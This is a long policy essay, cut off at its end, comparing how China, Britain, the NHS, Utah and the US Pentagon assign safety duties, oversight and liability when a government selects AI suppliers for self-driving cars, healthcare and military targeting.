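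The Chinese draft is surprisingly mild here. A testing agency that falsifies results would pay 50,000 to 200,000 yuan and could lose its licence, but the chapter on penalties sets no specific fine for a manufacturer that withholds crash data. Data laws might fill the gap. A simpler remedy would be to presume that the system was on, and at fault, whenever the manufacturer cannot produce a complete record, which would give the company a strong reason to keep one.

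The draft does help the people in a crash in one way: the police must give the parties a copy of the report from any expert examination they commission, so a family would see at least some of the evidence. The family then has three days to ask for a second examination, which is very little time to find someone who understands driving software.

### Do the suppliers and the city get away?

The worry about nuclear suppliers is that they have no financial reason to be careful. The same worry applies here to the map supplier that missed the roadworks and the road crew that put out no signs.

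This worry is mostly misplaced when it comes to compensation, because neither law channels claims as strictly as nuclear law does. The Chinese draft keeps road builders and maintenance bodies liable for bad roads, and article 155 makes whoever should have put up warning signs pay for the harm. Parts makers remain liable for defects. It is less clear whether a map supplier or a mobile network would be liable, because the draft mentions products and roads but not data or connections. The manufacturer could still use its contracts to make suppliers pay their share, and a large carmaker is much better placed to negotiate that than an injured worker.

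The worry is more serious for evidence. 雨前产经观察's *自动驾驶责任入法* (2026), an industry commentary, points out that the carmaker has the car's logs, the driving platform may have the cloud data, and different city departments have the records of roadworks and traffic lights. Article 98 lets the police retrieve data from the automated vehicle but does not mention the other records, and the traffic police may be reluctant to press another department of their own city. Britain's inspectors are better placed because they investigate the incident as a whole and are not trying to win a case against the company.

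Cities escape accountability most easily in both countries. Wuhan decided which roads Baidu's cars could use, and neither article 93 nor article 155 covers a badly judged permit. A national law could require a city to publish the safety evidence behind each permit. Residents could then ask why the city had accepted that evidence, though the law would not make the city pay.

### The four questions under each law

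Both laws are a better answer to the first question, who has the safety duty, than a champion title. China names the manufacturer or importer. Britain names the authorised entity and, for driverless services, the operator, so its law fits robotaxis better.

Independent checking is less secure. In China, qualified agencies test the cars, and the Ministry of Public Security leads the later risk assessments. The ministry has less stake in selling robotaxis than the city that invited them, but the local traffic police would still handle most cases. In Britain, the transport secretary authorises the companies, appoints the inspectors and belongs to a government that wants the industry to grow. The inspectors will need enough staff, and the freedom to publish findings that embarrass the transport secretary.

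Britain's law is stronger on paper for obtaining the facts, because it makes withholding safety information a crime. Under the draft, the Chinese police could obtain a lot of information, including data on incidents in which nobody was hurt, but nothing in the chapter on automated vehicles would require them to share it with stranded passengers. In both countries, insurers are the first to pay most victims, and a company's largest risk is losing permission to use its system.

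Officials will hesitate to use that last penalty on a company that carries most of a city's passengers, just as they would with a champion. A general law makes this less likely because rivals can qualify under the same rules and take over some routes.

Choosing a firm has one practical advantage, which is speed. The Chinese bill has no date and the British system is due in 2027. A city that gives a company a permit tomorrow can require tamper-proof logs, a staffed help desk and a public report after every serious failure. The city can put the same terms in every other company's permit.

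## Who is responsible when a government picks a firm for healthcare AI?

Health systems mostly hold a person responsible, unlike the new laws on self-driving cars in China and Britain, which move blame away from the person at the wheel. A licensed clinician signs the diagnosis or prescription, whatever software prepared it, and a hospital is usually responsible for the clinician. A public body that picks an AI supplier adds a company to this chain. China did so by naming a national champion and England by signing contracts, neither of which changed anyone's legal duties. The US state of Utah did change them, by excusing companies from licensing rules.

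### Tencent's title and the device regulator

In 2017, China's science ministry named Tencent a national champion for healthcare AI, which gave the company access to public medical data. By 2019, its imaging product, Miying, was in use in Shenzhen. DigiChina describes a partnership with a hospital in the city that let residents have their retinas screened remotely for diabetic damage, to relieve pressure on the public health system.

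The National Medical Products Administration, not the science ministry, decides whether a hospital may rely on such software. It sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Under its 2021 guidance on AI software, the class depends on what the program does and how well established its algorithm is. A program that only measures or processes an image is normally Class II, which provincial regulators approve. If a program uses a new algorithm to suggest a diagnosis or a treatment, it is Class III, and the maker needs national approval. The company that holds the approval must monitor the product, report injuries and recall it if it proves dangerous.

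A platform title plays no part in this procedure, and it did not put Tencent first. The regulator gave its first Class III approval for AI software to Keya Medical in January 2020, for a program that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. That August it approved the first two programs for diabetic eye disease, the subject of Tencent's Shenzhen project. They came from Airdoc and another company, neither of which had a platform.

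The national champion title may have helped Tencent earlier. Shenzhen residents were using its screening service before the regulator had granted Class III approval to any program for diabetic eye disease. Tencent may have run the service as research, or with a doctor reading every photograph. Either way, a firm with official backing probably finds it easier to persuade a hospital to try an unproven product, and the first patients to use such a product take the greatest risk.

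Liability follows China's Civil Code, which does not mention platforms either. Under article 1218, a patient harmed by a careless diagnosis claims compensation from the hospital, not the doctor. If a defective device caused the harm, the patient can claim from either the maker or the hospital under article 1223, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from the maker. The doctor still has final sign-off. National rules on online medicine from 2022 forbid AI software from taking a doctor's place and ban automatically generated prescriptions.

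### DeepMind and the Royal Free

In the best-known early case in England, the regulator found against the hospital. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI laboratory DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app that warns staff when a patient's kidneys may be failing. The app used a fixed NHS formula, not machine learning. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law. Patients had no reason to expect that the trust would use their records to test an app, and the trust had not properly told them.

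The regulator ruled against the Royal Free trust, which it treated as the data controller, with DeepMind as the trust's processor. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, only controllers had duties that the regulator could enforce. A controller "determines the purposes and means" of using personal data, according to the legal definition repeated in NHS England's *Federated Data Platform* framework, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. DeepMind knew far more about the technology, but it owed its duties to the trust under their contract. The trust had to sign an undertaking to put things right but paid no fine.

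None of the 1.6 million patients received compensation. One of them, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of them all for misuse of private information. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024, because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim to cover everyone. Each patient could in theory sue alone, but hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to do so.

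A supplier in DeepMind's position has less protection today. Since 2018, processors have had their own security duties. In March 2025 the regulator fined a processor for the first time, ordering Advanced Computer Software, which supplies IT to the NHS, to pay £3.07 million over a ransomware attack. But the controller is still responsible for the decision to share records, which was the problem at the Royal Free.

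### Palantir's contract with the NHS

NHS England made a much larger choice in November 2023, when it awarded the contract for its Federated Data Platform to a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data firm. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that the platform connects records that hospitals keep in separate systems, so that staff can schedule operations or manage waiting lists. An error on the platform is therefore more likely to leave a patient off a waiting list than to cause a scan to be misread, though this can harm a patient with cancer just as much.

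Each hospital trust and regional health board controls the data in its own version of the platform, and NHS England controls the data in the national version. For a core component of the national version, NHS England (2025) lists itself as controller, Palantir as processor and Amazon Web Services as Palantir's subprocessor. A patient with a privacy complaint can start with the trust. Responsibility for a fault in the shared software is less clear, because the fault could affect every trust at once and each trust controls only its own version. NHS England has set up a national group, with members from the organisations that use the platform, to oversee how all the versions handle data.

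Two general standards based on the Health and Social Care Act 2012 cover clinical safety. According to the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a safety document for NHS data standards, DCB0129 applies to organisations that build software and DCB0160 to care organisations that deploy it. The builder keeps a log of everything that could go wrong, and its clinical safety officer, who must be a clinician, approves each version. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements, the supplier gives the hospital this log, a risk plan and a safety report so that the hospital can make its own assessment.

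At least two organisations, the supplier and the hospital, have to accept the risk before patients depend on the system. But both usually want it to go live, and the hospital works largely from hazards the supplier identified. If the supplier overlooked that merging two records could delete a referral, the hospital may well overlook it too. When a trust's own staff build a tool on the platform, the trust may have to do the supplier's job as well as its own.

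When NHS England published its contract with Palantir in December 2023, it hid most of the section on protecting personal data, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024). Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir's NHS data contract* (2024) reported that 417 of the 586 pages were completely blank. The group began legal action, and NHS England published a fuller version. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, found the data terms fairly reassuring once it could read them, so NHS England had apparently hidden terms that would have helped its case. The data terms include a ban on sending personal data out of the UK without the NHS's written consent.

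NHS England could have ended the contract in March 2027, after its first three years, if it gave notice by December 2026. MPs urged it to do so. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) calls Palantir's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness" and recommends an in-house replacement or a British supplier. The government's reply in October neither promised this nor ruled it out, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

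On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would continue until 2029. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the government will start looking for a new contractor in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. Hegarty (2026) objects in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, on behalf of the campaign group Foxglove, that ministers could have given Palantir notice straight away.

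A two-year extension would end in March 2029. If the government starts the tender in July 2027, it will choose a supplier in January 2029 and have only two months to move every hospital across. If it starts after September, the contract will expire before a supplier is chosen. The original deal allows for seven years, so ministers could extend it again. An independent review of the platform, led by Imperial College London, will deliver its final report in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of the next supplier.

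If Palantir's software had a serious safety failure, trusts could stop using the faulty tool within a day, but the NHS would need about two years to replace the company. The current criticism doesn't show how the NHS would treat Palantir after such a failure, because critics object to the company's politics, the dependence on one supplier and the thin evidence of benefits, not to injuries.

### Utah's exemptions for AI prescribers

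Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with a licensing agency to relax a rule for one company and one product, for an initial twelve months. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five healthcare companies with such agreements. Each agreement is a designation, since it lets a named firm do something its competitors are not allowed to do. But the companies are not national champions, because the state does not endorse them or expect them to lead an industry.

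Nolla Health's agreement, reached in October 2026, allows its AI to diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels from a short list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

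The state office's general description of these pilots differs a little. It requires two physicians to approve each early prescription and a monthly sample of at least 10 percent in the last stage. Before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, the AI's decisions must match theirs at least 95 percent of the time, and the AI must not have missed any condition that should stop it, such as pregnancy.

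A 10 percent sample finds common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If the AI makes the same mistake with seven patients, a reviewer has about a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of seeing at least one of them. The chance reaches 90 percent only after 22 patients. That delay may be acceptable when the mistake is minor, such as a cream that irritates the skin.

Nolla's patients get better terms than Baidu offered its riders. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the service. Nolla's user terms may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and the office reviews them before launch. Patients can still sue for malpractice. The agreement restrains only the state's licensing division, which would normally act against anyone who practises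 medicine without a licence.

The office also requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI errors, or to self-insure, before they enrol a patient. Self-insurance could leave a patient with very little compensation. Nolla's plans start at $4.99 a month, so a thousand customers on the cheapest plan would bring in about $60,000 a year, much less than a serious malpractice claim can cost.

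A company must report a severe injury, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every decision the AI makes. The office also gets monthly safety summaries, and outside auditors examine records of the AI's decisions with the patients' identities removed. These requirements apply to a product that treats spots, and they are far more than China's science ministry asks of Tencent.

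### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Utah's first agreement of this kind, with the company Doctronic, was weaker. Both sides signed it in October 2025, although its text is still headed "draft" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026)). Doctronic's AI may only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, but it can do so for 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's drug list includes blood thinners.

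Physicians were to approve renewals for the first 250 patients in advance, review those for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5 to 10 percent each month. At 5 percent, the AI would have to repeat a mistake with 45 patients before a reviewer had a 90 percent chance of seeing it, and a mistake with a blood thinner can kill a patient. Doctronic has to report complaints and any bad outcomes it hears about, but the agreement sets no deadline for these reports and does not require insurance. The company also promises to cover any losses its work causes the two state agencies, so the state that granted the exemption does not expect to pay for an accident.

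Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and the office presents this as a guarantee that someone is accountable for each order. However, under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician who only lends their name and never deals with the patient or another provider. A patient could still sue the physician, but the physician's licence is not at risk. This is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched".

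In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made and strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

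The pilot continued with changes. The office removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Physicians now approve the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs in advance. This is an improvement, because a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence about performance with heart drugs. A working group of the board now sees new proposals before they are approved, but it can only advise.

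The early results look good. In slides for the board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another and that the AI tended to be too cautious. But agreement is a limited test, because a reviewer who reads only the questions the AI asked the patient will not notice if it left out an important one.

*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that backed the board, argues that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equal accountability. The Doctronic agreement does nearly the reverse, because the named physician escapes discipline while the company can still be sued. Public Citizen is right that software has no licence to lose, but the state can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time for any reason. Patients would then have to ask a doctor for renewals again, which is inconvenient but possible,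 so Utah can threaten to end the agreement much more easily than NHS England can make a similar threat to Palantir.

### The four questions in China, England and Utah

| | Tencent's imaging software | Palantir's NHS platform | Utah's AI prescribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the safety duty? | The holder of the device approval for the software; the hospital for the diagnosis | The builder for the software; the trust for its use and its data | The company, with a named physician on each prescription |
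| Who checks independently? | The device regulator, which did not award the title | The data regulator on privacy; clinical sign-off stays with the builder and the trust | The state office that signed the agreement, with outside auditors |
| Who can obtain the facts? | The device regulator and the hospital | The NHS bodies; the public after a legal fight over the contract | The state office; the public can read the agreements |
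| Who bears the consequences? | The hospital or the maker, which can settle the bill between them | The trust first, then Palantir as far as the contract or a fine reaches | The company or its insurer |

China has the most independent check of the three, at least on paper, because the ministry that wanted Tencent to succeed has no say in approving its products. In Utah, the same office has to both encourage innovation and protect the public.

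### Following one missed diagnosis

In an invented example, a hospital uses AI to screen the eyes of people with diabetes. The software passes a photograph as normal, a doctor who has 200 photographs to sign that afternoon signs this one off, and eight months later the patient loses the sight in one eye. The maker had tested the software with one brand of camera and mentioned this in the manual, but the hospital had since bought another brand.

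In both China and England, the patient would first claim against the hospital, which is responsible for its doctors' mistakes. She has to show that the doctor was careless and that earlier treatment would have saved her sight. This claim fails if the damage was so faint that many competent doctors would have missed it.

A patient whose disease was missed could argue that the software was defective, but a single miss does not prove a defect. Suppose the regulator approved the program on evidence that it finds 90 percent of cases. Among 1,000 people with the disease, it will miss 100 even when it works exactly as approved. If doctors catch half of those, 50 patients will go home with a wrong result, and many of them will have nobody to claim compensation from. If the doctors have come to trust the software and catch only 10, 90 patients will go home with a wrong result. A hospital can test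 how well its doctors check the software's results by adding photographs of known disease without telling them and counting how many they catch.

In English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it is uncertain whether software on its own counts as a product.

The patient's best argument is probably the camera, because the hospital used the software in conditions the maker had not tested. That was careless, and a court would have good reason to make the hospital pay. The maker could use the same fact in its defence if the hospital tried to recover the money. If a ministry had picked the software for the hospital, the hospital would normally still pay, because choosing a supplier does not make the ministry responsible for how a hospital uses the product.

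If Nolla's AI mistakes a skin cancer for acne, a Utah patient has no hospital to claim compensation from. The patient can sue Nolla, which cannot use its user terms to avoid liability. The patient can also sue the named physician, who may respond that they never treated the patient. How much the patient receives may depend on whether Nolla bought insurance or insured itself.

All of these claims depend on records. China's Civil Code presumes that a hospital was at fault if it hides, falsifies or destroys a patient's medical records. It has no such rule for a software maker's logs, which would show which version of the program analyzed the photograph and how close it came to raising an alarm. A public body that buys software for a whole health system could require the maker to keep those logs and give them to any patient who asks.

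## How does defence procurement divide responsibility between the state and its contractors?

People hurt by a mistaken air strike usually can't sue anyone. In the United States, the military takes responsibility for using a weapon, but the law blocks most claims against the government over combat and gives part of that protection to the companies that supplied the equipment. The protection for suppliers assumes that the government knew what it was buying. That assumption is reasonable for a helicopter hatch, but much less so for a trained AI model, because no specification fully describes the model's behaviour.

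### From the laboratory to the commander

A military AI system usually starts with a model developer, which trains a general model. A prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract and manages the subcontractors, builds the model into software that soldiers can use. A programme office in the Pentagon sets the requirements, pays for the work and accepts it. Test officials check whether the system works in realistic conditions. In the field, an operator uses it and a commander decides what to attack.

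The best-known example is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Google worked on it first but let its contract lapse after its staff protested. Palantir now supplies the main software, the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports on one screen and suggests targets. The army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent programme.

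In July 2025 the Pentagon announced prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI laboratories: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some of their models also reached soldiers inside another company's product. *The Last Checkpoint* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude entered classified networks through Palantir. A laboratory can therefore contract directly with the government on one job and be a subcontractor on another, where its warnings about the model may have to pass through the prime contractor.

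The Pentagon backed four rival model developers instead of choosing a single champion, and it soon needed the alternatives. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, Anthropic lost its place after a dispute over an any-lawful-use term, and a federal appeals court backed its removal from the defence supply chain. The term would let the government use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the supplier's own limits. Palantir has no such group of rivals inside Maven, so it is harder to punish.

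### Who signs for an autonomous weapon?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They must verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",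 that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

With three signatures, an investigator can easily find out who approved a weapon, though each signatory can claim to have relied on the other two. The larger gap is that the reviews exempt semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve probably falls outside the review, as does the missile an operator then fires, even if the AI did most of the choosing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds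 it unclear where AI that proposes whole courses of action would fit.

Officials have not made this any clearer. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that this phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy, and it is not in the 2023 text either. The directive allows a weapon to choose its own targets if the required officials approve the weapon.

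On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). That deadline has passed, and no new version seems to have appeared publicly. In late September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 reviews as current.

### A smaller test office

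Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than the army, navy and air force would judge whether their new weapons worked. The office approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides how much retesting a changed system needs.

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other testing and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's defence bill would give it the added responsibility of ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

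The services still run their own tests, and there is no public sign that the cuts have caused an accident. But the office was the most independent tester, and AI makes its job harder. Wood and Hamilton explain that models benefit from retraining on fresh battlefield data, but that small changes in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. They add that testing one version can take longer than building the next. If a full test takes six months and the developer releases a new version every two months, the version that passes is three releases old.

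Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and military advisers inside defence firms so that review happens during development. This would probably find problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. However, the advisers would have input only at the company's discretion, so they could not replace a tester who can inspect without the company's invitation.

### When the supplier has a defence

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not open the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the water. American law bars suits against the government over injuries that arise from military service, so his father sued the manufacturer's parent company, United Technologies.

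In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in *Boyle, Personal Representative of the Heirs and Estate of Boyle*, that a supplier of military equipment can sometimes escape liability for a defective design. Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that military design involves trade-offs between safety and fighting power, which the government should make without a jury second-guessing it, and that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits back to the government through higher prices. William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the rule could cover any made-to-order gadget whose plans the government had looked at. Kreindler, a law firm that represents accident victims, points out in *Military Contractors Attempt to Bar Tort Liability* that Congress never enacted this protection.

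To use the government contractor defence, a supplier must prove that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes this test from a later court decision.

**Precise specifications.** A contract for targeting software might require it to identify 95 percent of vehicles correctly, which specifies the result precisely but leaves the design open. The court gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling power, it hasn't chosen the design, so the supplier can follow the government's order and still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. The court took a similar view of stock helicopters ordered by model number. A commercial AI model that the Pentagon buys by name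 looks much like the stock helicopter.

A supplier could reply that officials studied the test results, knew the error rate and accepted that particular version. That argument has some force if officials knew about the flaw that caused the accident, but much less if nobody had noticed it, because the government could not have considered it when deciding to accept the system.

If the contract requires the software to identify 97 percent of vehicles correctly in testing and it does, the supplier would meet the conformity condition even if the software later mistook a school bus for a missile launcher. That error may be among the 3 percent the contract allows. Retraining the software after testing could help the victim's case, because the supplier would also have to show that the version in use at the time met the specification.

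The court added the warning condition because suppliers would otherwise gain by keeping quiet about risks. But it covers only dangers the supplier knew about. A developer that tests its model thoroughly has more to disclose than one that barely tests it, so the rule does little to encourage testing. A general notice that the model can make mistakes should not be enough, because the programme office could not act on it.

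Courts have little experience applying these conditions to machine-learning models. The defence looks strongest for a system that the government helped to design and tested for years, and weakest for a general chatbot adapted in a hurry.

### The SAFETY Act

Congress limited the liability of one group of suppliers through the SAFETY Act of 2002, which lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism technologies, including software. If an approved product fails in a terrorist attack, victims can sue only the seller, and only up to the amount of insurance the department required it to carry. This resembles nuclear liability channelling, except that no public fund pays above the limit.

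Certification, a higher level of approval, adds a presumption that the government contractor defence applies. To overcome it, victims must prove that the seller deceived the department through fraud or wilful misconduct when applying for certification. The seller does not have to persuade a court that the specifications were precise. This is considerably more favourable to AI sellers than the defence in *Boyle*. Approvals normally last five to eight years, a long time for software that may change every few months, though the seller has to report significant modifications.

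The Act could cover an AI system that scans bags at a stadium and misses a bomb. It would not help the supplier after a mistaken American air strike, because that is not an act of terrorism under the law.

### One clinic, listed as a rocket store

Suppose an American unit at war abroad bombs a building that its database lists as a rocket store. The building has been a clinic for two years, and the strike kills eleven people. The targeting software had ranked it as a likely military site, with a score of 94 percent. The operator had 80 targets to review in an eight-hour shift, or six minutes each, and ordering a new satellite image took twenty minutes.

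| | What it knew | What it could have done | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model often treats old records as current; it told the prime contractor | Fix this, or warn the Pentagon directly | Losing work |
| Prime contractor | The warning, and that the main screen did not show the age of a record | Display the date | A poor performance rating; in theory, a ban from new contracts |
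| Programme office | Users had asked for dates on the screen | Delay the release instead of the dates | Officials' careers |
| Test office | The software did well with an up-to-date database | Test it with an old one | Criticism from Congress |
| Operator | The label and the score | Ask for a new picture | A reprimand or a military trial |
| Commander | The number of targets and the time for each | Slow the pace | The same, and losing the command |

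The families could not win a suit against the US government, because federal law keeps it immune from claims over wartime combat and injuries abroad. They would probably lose against the companies too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis, and a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in 1992. A court might now treat a company differently if the company had ignored the military's instructions, but the prime contractor in the example had not.

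If the bomb had killed American soldiers, their families could sue the companies, which would then need the *Boyle* defence. This defence protects a supplier better the more the government knew about the defect. The programme office would be the companies' best witness, because it knew that the screen showed no dates and accepted the software anyway. The prime contractor could therefore argue that the government had approved this feature and needed no warning about it. The developer would have more trouble, because it had warned only the prime contractor.

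Discipline falls mostly on military personnel. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the building for one the Taliban had seized. At least 42 people died. The military disciplined 16 of its members, including a general, but brought no criminal charges, and it offered families $6,000 for each death as condolence rather than compensation. In the clinic example, the operator and the commander would likewise be the easiest to punish. But if the inquiry asks Thompson's narrower question of who left the date off the screen, it will find that the prime contractor and the programme office did.

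It is also hard to fault the operator for approving targets at the pace the commander had set. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time available to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That is one every 86 seconds on average, though many teams would have shared the work.

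The Pentagon could refuse the companies future contracts. The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, which include making AI reliable and controllable, so officials could use this instruction against a supplier of unsafe software. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) describes the instruction as aimed at companies that limit how the government uses their models. The memorandum also allows exceptions of up to a year, and a company as hard to replace as Palantir would be an obvious candidate.

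Even a developer that wanted to fix the model after the strike might have to wait, because the memorandum requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Soldiers need that assurance in the middle of a battle, but it also makes the official who must approve a repair responsible for any delay once the developer has reported a dangerous flaw. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon needs the contractor's permission to modify the software, so whether it could make the repair itself depends on the rights it negotiated.

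### Who answers in public?

The case for leaving responsibility with the military is democratic, because voters can remove a government that bombs the wrong building but not the chief executive of an AI company. If companies had to pay for every mistaken strike, they would reasonably want a say in choosing targets, and few people would want them to have it. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS put the responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command". Commanders are also the only people in the chain who know everything that matters about a strike, including what they would risk by waiting.

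This is a good reason for the state to answer for the use of force, but a supplier should still answer for hiding a defect. It also depends on the state actually answering, and a commander's explanation to a superior may never reach voters. Immunity and secrecy together can leave the public with no explanation from anyone. The public could learn more if the military published its inquiries, or if victims could sue, because a judge could then demand at least some of the records.

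The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 seriously tests the arrangement. It killed 168 people, and American personnel had ignored warnings about old information in the database, according to CNN reporting relayed by Σγούρδου (2026). NOTUS reports that the school had been wrongly labelled a military facility. Public reports do not establish whether AI proposed the target.

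The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the Minab school strike in March and interviewed people involved, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relies partly on CNN. By July, *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (Mabourakh, 2026) was accusing the government of withholding the finished findings. PressTV, an Iranian state outlet, later published what it presented as their substance in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), but Iran has an obvious interest in the story. The military's findings do not seem to be public more than nine months after Minab, whereas it published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages on Kunduz within seven months.

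The public can see little of the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons. When Breaking Defense asked in 2023, the Pentagon would not say whether particular weapons had gone through them. The Senate committee's bill would help by requiring records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS. Legislators can read classified material, so the reports would give them evidence to judge without revealing it to the enemy, though victims would learn little.

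The Pentagon is putting drones and other unmanned weapons under fewer people. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth ordered a single portfolio manager for them in July 2026. He has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress could question one four-star commander more easily than a dozen scattered offices. But the Pentagon also wants buying powers for the command, so the same organisation could choose a weapon, accept it and use it, with a shrunken test office as the main outside check. The Pentagon's planners intend to discuss these powers with Congress by the end of December. They write that if Congress does not pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate existing powers. Legislators would then lose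 an easy opportunity to ask for stronger testing in return for the new powers.

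## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show about who sets the limits?

A supplier that thinks its AI is unsafe for some military purpose can refuse to sell it for that purpose. Anthropic refused two uses of its model Claude in February 2026. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence work, and two courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal. The dispute made it clearer that the government decides how the military uses AI. It also made objecting much more expensive for suppliers, who are often the first to know where a model is unreliable.

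### How the two sides fell out

The fullest account of the facts is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has had a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic allowed military users to do things its ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations. But it never allowed them to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the AI would identify a target and launch the attack itself.

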